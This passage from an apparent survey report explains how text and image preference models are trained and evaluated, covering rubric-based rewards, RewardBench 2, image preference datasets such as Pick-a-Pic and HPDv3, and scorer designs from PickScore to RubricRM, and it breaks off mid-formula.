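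Preference models trained specifically to reason have a mixed record. *Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists RM-Bench scores of 83.9% and 85.4% for two such models, RM-R1 and RRM, each with 32 billion parameters. Both scored higher than the older 70-billion-parameter single-score model, at 75.4%, but lower than the much smaller Skywork model, at 92.8%. The models differ in training data as well as design, so these scores don't isolate the effect of reasoning.

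### Rubrics as rewards

A rubric makes the reasons for a score explicit from the start. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had language models write a separate rubric for each of about 40,000 medical and scientific questions. They gave the models a reference answer, written by an expert or a stronger model, and asked for 7 to 20 criteria. Each criterion had to make sense by itself so that a grader without expert knowledge could check it. Each also carried one of four labels: essential, important, optional or pitfall. Pitfalls are common mistakes, which the researchers phrased positively for scoring ("the response avoids misinformation").

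A judge model then decides whether an answer meets each criterion. If criterion j has weight w_j, and c_j is 1 when the answer meets it and 0 otherwise, the reward is

r = Σ w_j · c_j / Σ w_j.

Dividing by the total weight keeps every reward between 0 and 1, however long the rubric is. Gunjal and colleagues set the weights at 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls.

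Suppose the question is which scan best detects stones in the ureter. The first two criteria below come from examples that Gunjal and colleagues gave the rubric-writing model, and the other two are made up.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names non-contrast helical CT as the most sensitive scan (essential) | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Explains that this scan detects stones of varying size and composition (important) | 0.7 | No | Yes |
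| Is brief (optional) | 0.3 | Yes | Yes |
| Avoids claiming that a normal X-ray rules out a stone (pitfall) | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
| Reward | | 2.2 / 2.9 = 0.76 | 1.9 / 2.9 = 0.66 |

Answer A is correct but gives no explanation. Answer B describes CT accurately and then recommends ultrasound as more sensitive, yet its reward is only 0.10 lower. In a weighted sum, minor strengths can make up for a disqualifying error unless the essential criterion has a much larger weight or the developer gives no reward to answers that fail it. Gunjal and colleagues also found fixed weights brittle. Their best results came from a version in which the judge sees the whole rubric and gives one overall grade from 1 to 10.

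The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, with GRPO, sampling 16 answers to each question. On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with rubrics written by doctors, the best version scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than a model trained on a judge's grades without a rubric. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of advanced science, the gain was 7%. They identified the source of the improvement in a smaller experiment, with 3,500 HealthBench prompts for training and 1,000 others for testing.

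| Source of the training signal | Score on HealthBench |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's grade, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's grade, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| AI-written rubric, made without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by doctors | 34.8% |
| AI-written rubric, made with a reference answer | 35.9% |

Most of the gain came from giving the judge a reference answer, and turning that answer into a rubric added about four points. The paper calls even its weakest rubric method significantly better than grading against a reference answer, but the difference is 0.3 points. The weights seem to matter little, since rubrics without labels scored 38.8% in a further test, compared with 37.2% for complete rubrics. Keeping only the essential criteria gave 34.9%.

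The experiments have two limitations. GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and testing on HealthBench, so some of the gain there may be specific to that judge, though this can't explain the improvement on multiple-choice questions. Gunjal and colleagues also compared rubrics with the grades of a prompted judge, not with a preference model trained on human choices. Researchers have since applied rubrics to images.

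### Rewards checked by a program

Some tasks don't need a judge. If a maths problem has a known answer, a program can compare it with the generator's answer and return 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. For code, the program runs unit tests, which are short checks that a function returns the right output for given inputs. A program can also check formal instructions, such as a word limit or a banned letter. This approach is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Gunjal and colleagues note that it amounts to a rubric with a single criterion that a program can check.

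Such a check doesn't favour long or friendly answers, and it needs no annotators once someone has supplied the answers or tests. But it covers only what the program measures. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, points out that a reward for the final answer ignores the quality of the reasoning, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a sound proof. The survey describes rubrics that penalise faulty steps in maths, and cites a project that combined program checks for closed questions with rubrics for open ones and got better results than with either alone.

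Most everyday requests, such as those for creative writing, advice, or a judgment about which of two accurate explanations is clearer, have no correct answer to check against. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) conclude that training for general use still depends on learned preference models. Many requests are only partly checkable. If a user asks for a sonnet without the letter u, a program can check for the letter but not for the quality of the poem.

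### How researchers test text preference models

The usual test of a preference model is whether it picks an answer already known to be better. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a widely used benchmark of this type. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished requests that people had made to chatbots. New prompts matter because a preference model may have been trained on older public ones.

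The benchmark covers six areas:

| Area | Prompts | What the preference model has to recognise |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | The answer without factual errors |
| Precise instructions | 160 | The answer that obeys a rule such as "Answer without the letter u" |
| Maths | 183 | The correct solution |
| Safety | 450 | The answer that rightly complies or refuses |
| Focus | 495 | The answer that stays on topic |
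| Ties | 102 | That several answers are equally right |

In the first five areas, the preference model scores four answers, one of them right, and succeeds if the right one scores highest. Random choice would succeed 25% of the time, compared with 50% in a test with pairs, which leaves more room to tell good models apart. The ties area uses prompts with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". All correct answers should score above all wrong ones, and the gap between the two groups should be larger than the spread among the correct answers. Otherwise, a generator trained on the scores might learn to say "green" every time. The overall result is the plain average of the six areas.

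The table gives some of the highest published scores, with two reasoning preference models for comparison.

| System | Type | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B, experimental version | Single score | 86.5 |
| Skill-RM with extra material for each example | Judge with tools | 86.0 |
| Skill-RM | Judge with tools | 85.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B | Single score | 84.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Prompted judge | 81.1 |
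| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Prompted judge | 79.5 |
| RM-R1 32B | Reasoning preference model | 71.0 |
| RRM 32B | Reasoning preference model | 70.1 |

None of these systems uses the leading general models of late 2026, which may well judge better. Chen and colleagues' Skill-RM gives its judge, Qwen3.5-27B, a written procedure and a library of rubrics, checklists and checking programs. The judge retrieves what suits the task, records evidence for each criterion and then decides. Much of the benefit comes from how this material is organised. Simply adding the same kind of material to the judge's prompt lowered its average score over three benchmarks from 83.9 to 81.0, whereas the full procedure raised it to 86.2.

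Every model that Malik and colleagues compared was weak on precise instructions. The Skywork model scored highest, at 66.3%, although a short program can check many such instructions exactly. In *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), which used 70% of the benchmark's prompts, choosing a response by length alone succeeded 22.3% of the time, slightly less than chance.

High benchmark scores are useful only if they predict how well a preference model works in use. Malik and colleagues tested 113 preference models on best-of-16 selection, in which the model picks the best of 16 answers, with questions in maths, coding, general knowledge and other subjects. The correlation between a model's RewardBench 2 score and the quality of its picks was 0.87. Such a strong correlation is expected, because the benchmark and best-of-n selection both depend on which answer the model ranks first.

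RewardBench 2 scores were a much weaker guide to reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues used 17 of the preference models to train the same generator with PPO. The generator averaged 54.1 on nine tests before this training, and a version trained with DPO averaged 60.3. Suitable preference models with RewardBench 2 scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 raised it to about the same level as DPO. Some of the highest-scoring ones helped little, because they started from a different language model than the generator or had trained on different kinds of prompts. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a top model's training recipe to their own model instead of using the top model itself.

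*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the best preference models of the time, higher scores on the original RewardBench were associated with worse results after training.

### Why single-score models remain in use

The main reason to use a single score is that it takes less computation. A single-score model needs one pass through the network per answer, while a reasoning judge needs one for every token of its critique. Rubrics can multiply the work further. The medical rubrics of Gunjal and colleagues had 7.5 criteria on average, so checking each criterion separately for 16 answers takes about 120 verdicts per question, compared with 16 passes for a single-score model. Their speed also makes single-score models practical for screening large datasets. Liu and colleagues ran their own preference model over tens of millions of comparisons and sent only the doubtful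 ones to larger language models.

Single-score models can also score an answer to any prompt, because they need no rubric, reference answer or test suite. When Liu and colleagues released their 8-billion-parameter model, it beat every other open preference model on all seven benchmarks they used, which covered human preferences, correctness, safety and resistance to style bias.

That breadth has limits. Chen and colleagues report Kendall's rank correlations on IF-RewardBench, which tests whether a model ranks answers by how well they follow detailed instructions. A perfect ranking scores 1 and an unrelated one scores 0. The Skywork model averaged 0.13, Qwen3.5-27B with an ordinary prompt 0.41, and Skill-RM 0.52. RM-R1 and RRM write out their reasoning but scored only 0.05 and 0.07. The strength of the underlying language model probably matters more here than whether the output is a number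 or a critique.

Wang and colleagues try to record disagreement among annotators while keeping the speed of a single-score model. A language model processes the prompt and answer once, and a small diffusion model then turns random noise into a score. Repeating only the diffusion step, which takes little compute, gives a range of scores. When annotators are split over an answer, the scores can form two clusters instead of a single value in the middle, and in their tests this happened more often as disagreement increased. A developer can average the scores for normal use, or choose answers by a cautious low estimate to avoid those that some people would strongly dislike.

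## Where do records of people's image preferences come from?

By early 2023, researchers had trained language models on tens of thousands of human comparisons. Companies that ran image generators could record which pictures their users chose, but outsiders had no access to those records. Kirstain and colleagues built Pick-a-Pic, a large, open dataset, because they thought the lack of one largely explained why research on image generation had paid so little attention to preferences.

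Pick-a-Pic began as a web app that the researchers advertised on Twitter, Facebook, Discord and Reddit. A user writes a prompt, sees two images and either picks one or declares a tie. The app replaces the rejected image with a new one, and the user keeps choosing until they change the prompt. The images came from the diffusion models Stable Diffusion 2.1, Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 and versions of Stable Diffusion XL.

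The users were volunteers who wanted pictures, so the researchers could not train or test them in advance. The researchers required a Gmail or Discord login and limited each user to 1,000 interactions, raising the limit from time to time. They blocked prompts that contained certain phrases, and banned people who made sexual or otherwise unsuitable images, ran several copies of the app at once or made choices implausibly fast. The researchers acknowledge that some careless choices probably remain.

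The app had collected 968,965 judgments from 6,394 users when the paper appeared. The experiments used an earlier, filtered version with 583,747 training examples from 37,523 prompts and 4,375 users, an average of about 133 examples per user. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) found in *Human Preference Score v2* that 34.9% of the examples came from the 4.7% of distinct prompts that appeared more than 50 times. Kirstain and colleagues gave examples from frequent prompts less weight in training. For validation and testing, they used 1,000 prompts from 1,000 different users, with one comparison each. A later version of the dataset has 851,293 pairs from 58,960 prompts, according to *FestDPO* (2026).

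### Other collections

Other researchers chose different prompts, judges and tasks. Several took prompts from DiffusionDB, a public collection of 1.8 million prompts that people had written for Stable Diffusion. The table's figures for MHP, a dataset of preferences on several dimensions, come from *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025). HPD stands for Human Preference Dataset.

| Collection | Size | Source of prompts | Who judged | What they had to do |
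|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulacra Aesthetic Captions (2022) | Almost 200,000 ratings | Users | Users | Rate the beauty of single images |
| Lee and colleagues (2023) | 30,000 labels | Templates for number, colour and background | Crowdworkers | Label an image good or bad |
| HPD v1 (2023) | 25,000 choices | Discord users | Discord users | Pick the best of several images |
| ImageRewardDB (2023) | 137,000 comparisons | DiffusionDB | Trained annotators | Rate each image, then rank them all under written rules |
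| Pick-a-Pic (2023) | 584,000 comparisons | Users of the app | The same users | Pick the image they prefer, or a tie |
| HPD v2 (2023) | 798,000 comparisons | DiffusionDB, rewritten by ChatGPT, and photo captions | 57 contractors | Rank images by preference |
| MHP (2024) | 918,000 comparisons | Users and language models | Annotators | Compare images on several dimensions |
| RichHF-18K (2024) | 18,000 images | Pick-a-Pic | Annotators | Score each image, mark faulty regions and words |
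| HPDv3 (2025) | 1.17 million comparisons | Earlier datasets, photo captions, Midjourney users | Annotators who passed a test, and Midjourney users | Pick the better image, considering beauty, coherence and match with the prompt |

### Users or annotators

To measure how well outsiders can guess what users want, Kirstain et al. asked friends and colleagues to predict the choices of Pick-a-Pic users. These outsiders scored 68.0%, compared with 56.8% for random answers, under a scoring system that gave half a point in some cases involving ties.

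Hired annotators are easier to train and check. Xu and colleagues recruited theirs for ImageRewardDB through an annotation company, gave them written guidance and examples, and rejected applicants who agreed too rarely with the researchers and with other annotators. Inspectors then checked every annotation. Even so, two annotators agreed on only 65.3% of pairs, and two of the researchers agreed on 71.2%.

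Wu and colleagues were less strict about agreement when they collected HPD v2. Applicants ranked 300 groups of images as a test, but a low score did not rule them out if they could explain their choices. The researchers hired 61% of applicants, and checkers reviewed at least a tenth of the work. The researchers preferred contractors to anonymous internet users because they could find out who the contractors were and look for bias.

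Annotators also struggle with prompts that other people wrote. Many users add lists of style words to their prompts, some of them contradictory. About 28.5% of DiffusionDB prompts contain "artstation", the name of an art website, and 15% contain the name of the illustrator Greg Rutkowski. Wu and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite such prompts as clear sentences before generating the images. One prompt described the goddess Isis as high fantasy, in the manner of two named artists, and as both a Renaissance oil painting and a hyperrealist work. The rewritten version specified only a regal depiction of Isis. Annotators can judge the images more easily this way, but they are no longer comparing them against the user's original request.

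### Two images or several

Ranking several images at once produces more comparisons per prompt. A ranking of four images contains six pairs, so Wu and colleagues got 645,090 training comparisons from 107,515 rankings. K-Sort Arena, a leaderboard where people rank four images at a time, got 10,800 comparisons from about 1,800 votes, according to *K-Sort Eval* (2026). But these comparisons are not independent, since one careless ranking can spoil all six. Picking only the best of four is quicker but gives three comparisons instead of six, because it doesn't show how the other three images compare with each other.

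Kirstain and colleagues tried three designs in a pilot: four images without ties, two images without ties, and two images with ties. The third design kept users most engaged and gave the highest agreement between people. They did not try four images with ties, so the pilot doesn't show how much of the benefit came from having fewer images. Xu and colleagues had annotators rank the images for each prompt by sorting them into five slots, with at most two images in a slot. This allowed some ties but forced annotators to make some distinctions.

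### One verdict or several

Xu and colleagues had annotators first rate each image from 1 to 7 for its match with the prompt, its fidelity (whether it looked realistic, attractive and free of errors) and its overall quality. The annotators also ticked boxes for specific faults. Distorted bodies were the most common, averaging about 21% across types of prompt, followed by unwanted repetition at about 3%. The annotators then ranked the images, using written rules to settle conflicts between criteria. One rule put a less toxic image above a more toxic one even if the more toxic image matched the prompt better.

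RichHF-18K, which Liang and colleagues released in 2024, also records where an image's faults are. *ImageGem* (2025), which presents a dataset of individual users' behaviour, describes this feedback as a mixture of scores and heatmaps. A heatmap can show, for example, that the problem is in a hand rather than the background.

*EvalMuse-40K* (Han, Fan and colleagues, 2024) divided each prompt into elements, such as an object, a colour or a number. Annotators scored how well an image matched its prompt overall, then answered a yes/no question about each element. They also marked structural faults in faces, hands, limbs, animals and objects. The researchers expected people to agree more often about elements than about single words, which RichHF-18K uses. The drawback is the amount of labelling required, about a million annotations for 40,000 images.

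Separate verdicts matter because overall popularity is an imperfect guide to accuracy. *Arena-T2I Hard* (Ban, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 generators on long, demanding prompts and compared the results with Arena's image leaderboard. Recraft V4 was 29th on the leaderboard but fourth of the 11 at following prompts, while Hunyuan Image 3.0 was 15th on the leaderboard and tenth of the 11. The researchers call the leaderboard a weak proxy for faithfulness. This is fair for individual models, but the two orderings of the 11 generators have a rank correlation of about 0.65, so voters seem to reward accuracy to some extent.

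### HPDv3 and filtering by agreement

Ma and colleagues built HPDv3 to cover a wider range of quality than earlier datasets. They reused prompts from HPD v2 and generated new images for them with more recent models. They selected 57,759 good photographs from about 5 million on the internet, had vision-language models describe them, and gave the descriptions to image generators. Annotators could then compare a real photograph with generated versions of the same scene. They also added 331,955 images from Midjourney, a commercial generator, along with the choices its users had made.

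The researchers used paid annotators who had passed an entry test for everything except the Midjourney data. Twenty professional artists first judged 600 pairs, with about 80% agreement. Applicants then saw 20 of these pairs at random and had to answer at least 16 correctly. Someone guessing would pass about once in 170 attempts. Between 9 and 19 annotators judged each pair in the main dataset. The researchers told them to consider detail, artistry and beauty, and not to "only consider the text and image correlation".

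Ma and colleagues describe a 90% agreement threshold for the dataset, and they trained their preference model, HPSv3, on pairs with a confidence of at least 95%. Confidence can differ from the share of votes. In one of their examples, eight of nine annotators (89%) agreed, and the confidence was 98%.

To see what such filtering does, suppose that nine annotators judge each pair and the collector uses a simpler rule, keeping the pair only if at least eight of them agree.

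| Share of people who prefer image A | Chance that the pair is kept | Chance that a kept pair is labelled A |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4% | 50% |
| 60% | 7% | 95% |
| 75% | 30% | Over 99.9% |
| 90% | 77% | Over 99.9% |

This filter makes the labels much more reliable. When a pair splits people 60 to 40, a single annotator gives it the less popular label 40% of the time, but only 5% of the few such pairs that pass the filter have that label. The filter also removes most close pairs, so a preference model trained on the rest sees few small differences in quality, and the close pairs that remain look like clear wins. Pairs on which people have strong but opposite tastes are removed too. Each pair needs nine judgments, which could instead have provided single labels for nine pairs.

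Ma and colleagues report average agreement of 76.5% for HPDv3 and 59.9% for HPD v2, and take the difference as evidence that HPDv3 was better annotated. The 76.5% is well below their threshold, so it probably describes the pairs before filtering. The 59.9% is also hard to reconcile with the original HPD v2 paper, where agreement on the test set ranged from 61.6% to 93.1% across 45 pairings of models or photo collections, with an average of about 78%. The two papers must measure agreement differently or on different data. As with text, agreement also rises when the outputs differ more in quality, so a higher rate doesn't prove that the annotators were better.

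Other projects handle disagreement without simply discarding the pairs. When three annotators' scores for an image differed by two points or more, Han and colleagues collected further scores, up to six in total, and averaged them. *TIT-Score* (2025) describes a dataset in which 15 annotators judged each pair. Ten matching votes decided the result. Otherwise, an image could win if at least eight annotators had a preference and at least 75% of those chose it. *K-Sort Eval* takes a riskier approach and keeps only rankings that are consistent with the overall leaderboard. This removes mistakes, but also cases where a usually weaker generator made the best image.

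### Votes from leaderboards

The newest large source is public leaderboards such as Arena, which runs blind votes on images as well as text. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes a preference model trained on about 5 million of these votes, cast between 16 April 2025 and 7 June 2026 on images from more than 100 generators. As in Pick-a-Pic, the voters judge images made from their own prompts. The votes also cover current commercial models, which older datasets can't.

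Ban, Hsu and colleagues removed careless voters and low-quality prompts before training. *RSI Arena* (2026) describes similar cleaning on a smaller leaderboard for text. The leaderboard counted a vote only if the voter had had time to read both answers, and it excluded browsers that mostly failed this check. After further filtering, 1,291 of 1,685 votes remained. The organisers also included comparisons with one off-topic answer as attention checks, and voters passed 100 of 102.

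Some voters may be dishonest. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* describes an offline simulation of a text leaderboard without adequate defences, in which an attacker who worked out which model had written each answer could change the rankings with roughly a thousand votes. Cleaning the data also doesn't remove sincere biases, such as the preference for attractive faces that *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) documents.

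More votes help, though with diminishing returns. Ban, Hsu and colleagues trained preference models on different numbers of votes and used each to steer the same generator, FLUX.2-dev. A language model that can view images then compared the resulting images with the original generator's.

| Votes used to train the preference model | Win rate against the original generator |
|---|---|
| About 10,000 | 53.7% |
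| About 100,000 | 60.7% |
| About 500,000 | 61.1% |
| All, about 5.6 million | 64.2% |

The researchers ran each experiment only once, so the small step from 100,000 to 500,000 votes may be noise.

The researchers had to clean the prompts more strictly when they trained the generator itself. They removed requests to edit an existing image, very short prompts, prompts about obscure names and prompts in languages other than English. A generator trained on 10,000 filtered prompts did 3.6 percentage points better than one trained on 100,000 unfiltered prompts.

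Access remains a problem. All the researchers on this project work at Arena, and they released 1,000 training examples with the paper, so a company again holds most of the largest collection of image preferences.

### How old datasets go stale

A preference dataset contains images from the generators of its time. The training images in HPD v2 came from CogView2, DALL·E 2, Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0, and ordinary photographs. A preference model can learn from these images to penalise gross errors, but newer generators make fewer of them. The model increasingly has to judge subtler differences, which its training data rarely show. People also find these differences harder to judge. In the HPD v2 test set, annotators agreed 93.1% of the time when comparing Stable Diffusion 2.0 with GLIDE, a much weaker generator, but only 65.2% when comparing it with Stable Diffusion 1.4. Comparisons of language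 model outputs become outdated in the same way, so Bai and colleagues collected new ones for their model every week.

Ma and colleagues trained their network separately on three older datasets and tested each version on HPDv3. The table shows how often each version predicted people's choices.

| Training data | Accuracy on that dataset's own test | Accuracy on the HPDv3 test |
|---|---|---|
| ImageRewardDB | 65.5% | 63.4% |
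| Pick-a-Pic | 70.6% | 64.9% |
| HPD v2 | 82.3% | 66.6% |
| HPDv3 combined with parts of all three | – | 76.9% |

The gap between 66.6% and 76.9% suggests that old comparisons miss much of what matters for newer images. Age is probably only part of the explanation, because the datasets also differ in their annotators and instructions, and the combined version was trained on data similar to the test data.

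Old data can also limit a generator trained directly on them. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *When Preference Labels Fall Short*, note that many winning images in Pick-a-Pic have visible defects or unnatural colours. A newer generator trained on these may learn to imitate images worse than those it can already make. Yet *Seeing Through Preferences* (November 2026) still lists Pick-a-Pic, ImageReward and HPD among the primary sources of training data. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) used the first version of Pick-a-Pic for training three years after its release.

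Chen, Deng and colleagues tried to avoid collecting new human choices. They took professional photographs from HPDv3, used software to find the most eye-catching part of each, and had an old version of Stable Diffusion redraw that part, which usually made it worse. They treated the original photograph as the preferred image and the altered one as the rejected image. Two generators were trained first on the photographs and then on only 512 of these pairs. They did about as well on automatic measures as generators trained with conventional preference data.

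Photographs are limited as examples of what people want from image generators, because the main use of these generators, Kirstain and colleagues argue, is to create fiction. One prompt in Pick-a-Pic, for example, describes a giant squid towering over the Earth.

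## How is a preference model for images built?

Text preference models are usually language models with a new last layer, as in the InstructGPT project. Image preference models have no such obvious starting point because they must process an image as well as a prompt. Researchers have built them from CLIP, vision-language models and, more recently, image generators. Most still train with the Bradley–Terry loss or a close variant. The designs differ mainly in the network that processes the image and in the model's output, which may be a number, a probability distribution, a written judgment or answers to a list of questions.

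### Scorers built on CLIP

PickScore is the simplest design. It keeps CLIP's own formula, s(x, y) = E_txt(x) · E_img(y) · T, for the score of image y given prompt x. In training, the software scores both images of a comparison and converts the scores into probabilities with a softmax:

p̂₁ = exp s(x, y₁) / (exp s(x, y₁) + exp s(x, y₂)).

This equals σ(s(x, y₁) − s(x, y₂)), so it is the Bradley–Terry model in another form. The user's verdict supplies a target p, which is (1, 0) if the user chose the first image, (0, 1) for the second and (0.5, 0.5) for a tie. The loss is the KL divergence between the target and the prediction,

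p₁ (log p₁ − log p̂₁) + p₂ (log p₂ − log p̂₂),

where a term with a target of zero counts as zero. Take the earlier example, with scores of 1.2 and 0.4 and therefore probabilities of 0.69 and 0.31.

| User's verdict | Target | Loss | Push on the gap between the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| First image | (1, 0) | 0.37 | Wider, strength 0.31 |
| Tie | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.08 | Narrower, strength 0.19 |
| Second image | (0, 1) | 1.17 | Narrower, strength 0.69 |

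The loss for a tie falls to zero when the scores are equal, so ties teach the network which differences people don't care about.

Kirstain and colleagues started from a large version of CLIP and trained it for 4,000 steps with 128 comparisons each, slightly less than one pass through their data. This took under an hour on eight GPUs. They also tried a loss closer to CLIP's original one, in which each image is also compared with the images for all the other prompts in the same step, but accuracy on their test fell from 70.5% to 65.2%. An image made for a different prompt is usually easy to reject, so it probably does little to help the network learn to choose between two reasonable candidates.

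HPSv2 is also a fine-tuned version of CLIP, and differs from PickScore mainly in its training data. ImageReward adds a small network that outputs a number to BLIP, a model related to CLIP. BLIP's text network can use the image while it processes the prompt. As Kirstain and colleagues acknowledge, comparing these models' accuracy doesn't show whether size, starting network or training data matters most, because the models differ in all three.

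A known weakness of starting from CLIP is that it compresses the whole prompt into one vector and the whole image into another, and compares them only through a final inner product. *RubricRM* (Kan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that such scores are not very sensitive to how the parts of a prompt fit together, such as which object should have which colour.

### Scorers built on vision-language models

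A vision-language model processes the image and the words together, layer by layer, and retains much more knowledge from its earlier training. HPSv3 feeds the internal features of Qwen2-VL-7B, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, into a small network that computes the score. Ma and colleagues trained all the parameters on 48 GPUs, going through 1.5 million comparisons twice.

They also changed the output. Instead of a single score r, the network gives each image a normal distribution with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The predicted probability that the first image wins is the usual Bradley–Terry probability, averaged over all the scores that the two distributions allow:

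P = ∬ sigmoid(r₁ − r₂) · N(r₁ | μ₁, σ₁) · N(r₂ | μ₂, σ₂) dr₁ dr₂.

Here sigmoid is the logistic function, which this report writes elsewhere as σ. The loss is −log P, where P is the probability the model gives to the recorded choice. Wider distributions move the probability closer to one half. Suppose the means differ by 4.

| | Exact scores | Standard deviation of 3 for each image |
|---|---|---|
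| Probability that the higher-scoring image wins | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| Loss if the annotator chose it | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Loss if the annotator chose the other image | 4.02 | 1.65 |

With exact scores, one careless label produces a very large loss, and training shifts the scores to reduce it. Wide distributions reduce this damage but raise the loss on ordinary labels, so training widens them mainly where the labels for similar images conflict. A normal distribution has only one peak, so it can represent uncertainty about an image, but not a split where half of people love it and half dislike it. The diffusion-based text model of Wang and colleagues can represent such a split.

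The new loss helped less than the new starting network. It raised accuracy by 0.1 to 2.2 points over the ordinary loss on four test sets. Replacing CLIP with the 7-billion-parameter model raised accuracy on the HPDv3 test from 63.5% to 76.9%, while a version with 2 billion parameters reached only 66.3%. The CLIP figure looks a little low, because PickScore gets 65.6% on the same test although it learned from older images. The 7-billion-parameter model still beats PickScore by 11 points.

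### Scorers that separate several qualities

These models all merge beauty, realism and faithfulness into one score. MPS (Multi-dimensional Preference Score) is a CLIP-based scorer with an extra module that takes in the quality to be scored, such as aesthetics or match with the prompt, so the same picture can get a high score for one quality and a low score for another. VisionReward has a vision-language model answer a fixed list of yes/no questions about the image, then adds up the answers using fixed weights.

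A developer can see from such scores why an image did badly. But choosing between two images still requires a single ranking, which depends on how much each quality counts. Kan and colleagues object that VisionReward uses the same criteria and weights for every prompt, whereas realistic prompts need physical plausibility and creative ones need novelty. Weighting plausibility heavily would suit a product photograph but penalize the giant squid towering over the Earth.

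### Judges that answer in words

A vision-language model can also keep its normal text output and state its verdict in words. UnifiedReward does this for several judging tasks, and a later version, UnifiedReward-Think, writes out its reasoning first. Kan and colleagues tested versions of both built on the same 9-billion-parameter model. They used the image generation part of Multimodal RewardBench 2 (MMRB2), which has 1,000 pairs of images from recent generators, judged by experts. UnifiedReward chose the image the experts preferred in 57.9% of pairs, and UnifiedReward-Think did so in 65.5%. Reasoning probably accounts for some of this gain, but the two models may also differ in their training data.

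RewardDance asks a language model whether an image is better than a reference image and uses the probability of the answer "yes" as the score, so the model doesn't need to write free text. Scoring images this way keeps the task close to predicting the next token, which the model originally learned to do.

Ordinary grades are much coarser than such probabilities, as an experiment in *AutoRubric-T2I* (Kao, Huo and colleagues, 2026) shows. Qwen3-VL-8B, a general vision-language model, judged the MMRB2 pairs in two ways. Given both images at once, it chose the better one 59.4% of the time. When it graded each image separately, the better one got the higher grade in only 26.5% of pairs. Most of the shortfall came from ties, since the figures imply that the model gave both images the same grade about 63% of the time. Counting each tie as half correct raises the result to 58.0%, so the model could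 tell good images from bad ones about equally well in both settings. But a tie provides no information to a ranking method or training algorithm.

### Rubrics learned from comparisons

Researchers who grade images with rubrics, as Gunjal and colleagues did with medical answers, disagree about where the criteria should come from.

| Method | Source of the criteria | Weights | Verdict on each criterion | Human comparisons used |
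|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoRubric-T2I | Explanations of people's choices; one list for all prompts | Fitted to the choices | Probability of "yes" | 256 |
| RubricRM | The preference model writes new ones for each case | Chosen by the model | Score from 0 to 4 | 31,835 |
| RubricRL | A language model derives them from the prompt | Equal | Yes or no | None |

AutoRubric-T2I searches for a short list of rules that together reproduce people's choices between images. Kao and colleagues started with 256 pairs of images, selected for clear differences in quality and varied prompts. They gave each pair and the human choice to Gemini-3-Flash, a Google model, which generated an explanation of the choice and turned it into general rules. Qwen3-VL-8B then estimated the probability that each image satisfied each rule.

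The next step chooses the rules and their weights together. For comparison i and rule j, let Δ_ij be the probability for the chosen image minus the probability for the rejected one. The software finds the weights w that minimise

λ · Σ_j |w_j| − Σ_i log σ(Σ_j w_j · Δ_ij).

The first part is a penalty proportional to the total weight on the rules, and λ sets its strength. The second part is the Bradley–Terry loss, with a weighted sum of the rules as the score. If two rules are nearly the same, giving weight to both brings little benefit, so the weight of one usually drops to zero. The researchers kept up to 20 rules with positive weights. They then took 16 comparisons that these rules got wrong, had Gemini identify what was missing, added the new rules and fitted the weights again. Ten rounds took between two and four hours on four GPUs.

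Anyone can read the resulting lists. In the list that Qwen3-VL-8B used for HPDv3 comparisons, the rule with the largest weight, 1.52, concerns sophisticated lighting, colours and atmosphere. A rule about including every requested object has a weight of 0.50. Suppose a moody picture with a missing object gets probabilities of 0.9 for lighting and 0.2 for objects, and a plain but complete picture gets 0.5 and 0.9. On these two rules alone, the moody picture wins with a weighted total of 1.47 to 1.21. Under another rule, with a weight of 0.76, the judge should "prioritize compositional impact and atmospheric depth over literal semantic accuracy" when an image is much more beautiful. HPSv3 may have learned a similar preference from the same dataset, but nobody can read it off the network's parameters.

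Some rules seem to reflect quirks of the small sample. In one list for Pick-a-Pic, the rule with the most weight requires accurate materials for well-known objects and gives the brushed steel of a DeLorean car as its example. The judge's instructions are to answer "yes" whenever a rule mentions something the prompt did not request, so a rule this specific may affect very few images.

On MMRB2, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 62.5% with the rules learned from HPDv3. It scored 59.4% when it compared the images directly, the same as HPSv3. The rules did little for a stronger judge, Gemini-3-Flash, which scored 70.8% without them and 70.8% or 71.4% with them, depending on the dataset they came from. This suggests that the rules mostly supply judgment that weaker models lack. On new comparisons from its own dataset, HPSv3 still did better than Qwen3-VL-8B with rules, scoring 74.0% against 63.9%.

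### Rubrics written for each prompt

RubricRM writes a new rubric for each prompt and pair of images. It lists the criteria that matter for the request, gives them weights that add up to 1, describes what each score from 0 to 4 means and then scores both images. The image with the higher weighted total wins.

People had recorded only their choices, so Kan and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro write example rubrics and scores. They told Gemini which image people had preferred, and discarded examples whose totals contradicted that choice. RubricRM first learned to imitate these examples. Reinforcement learning then improved its scoring, with the rubric held fixed so that its scores could be compared with Gemini's criterion by criterion. For each criterion the reward is

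b · φ, where b = 1 − |Δ_pred − Δ_ref| / 8.

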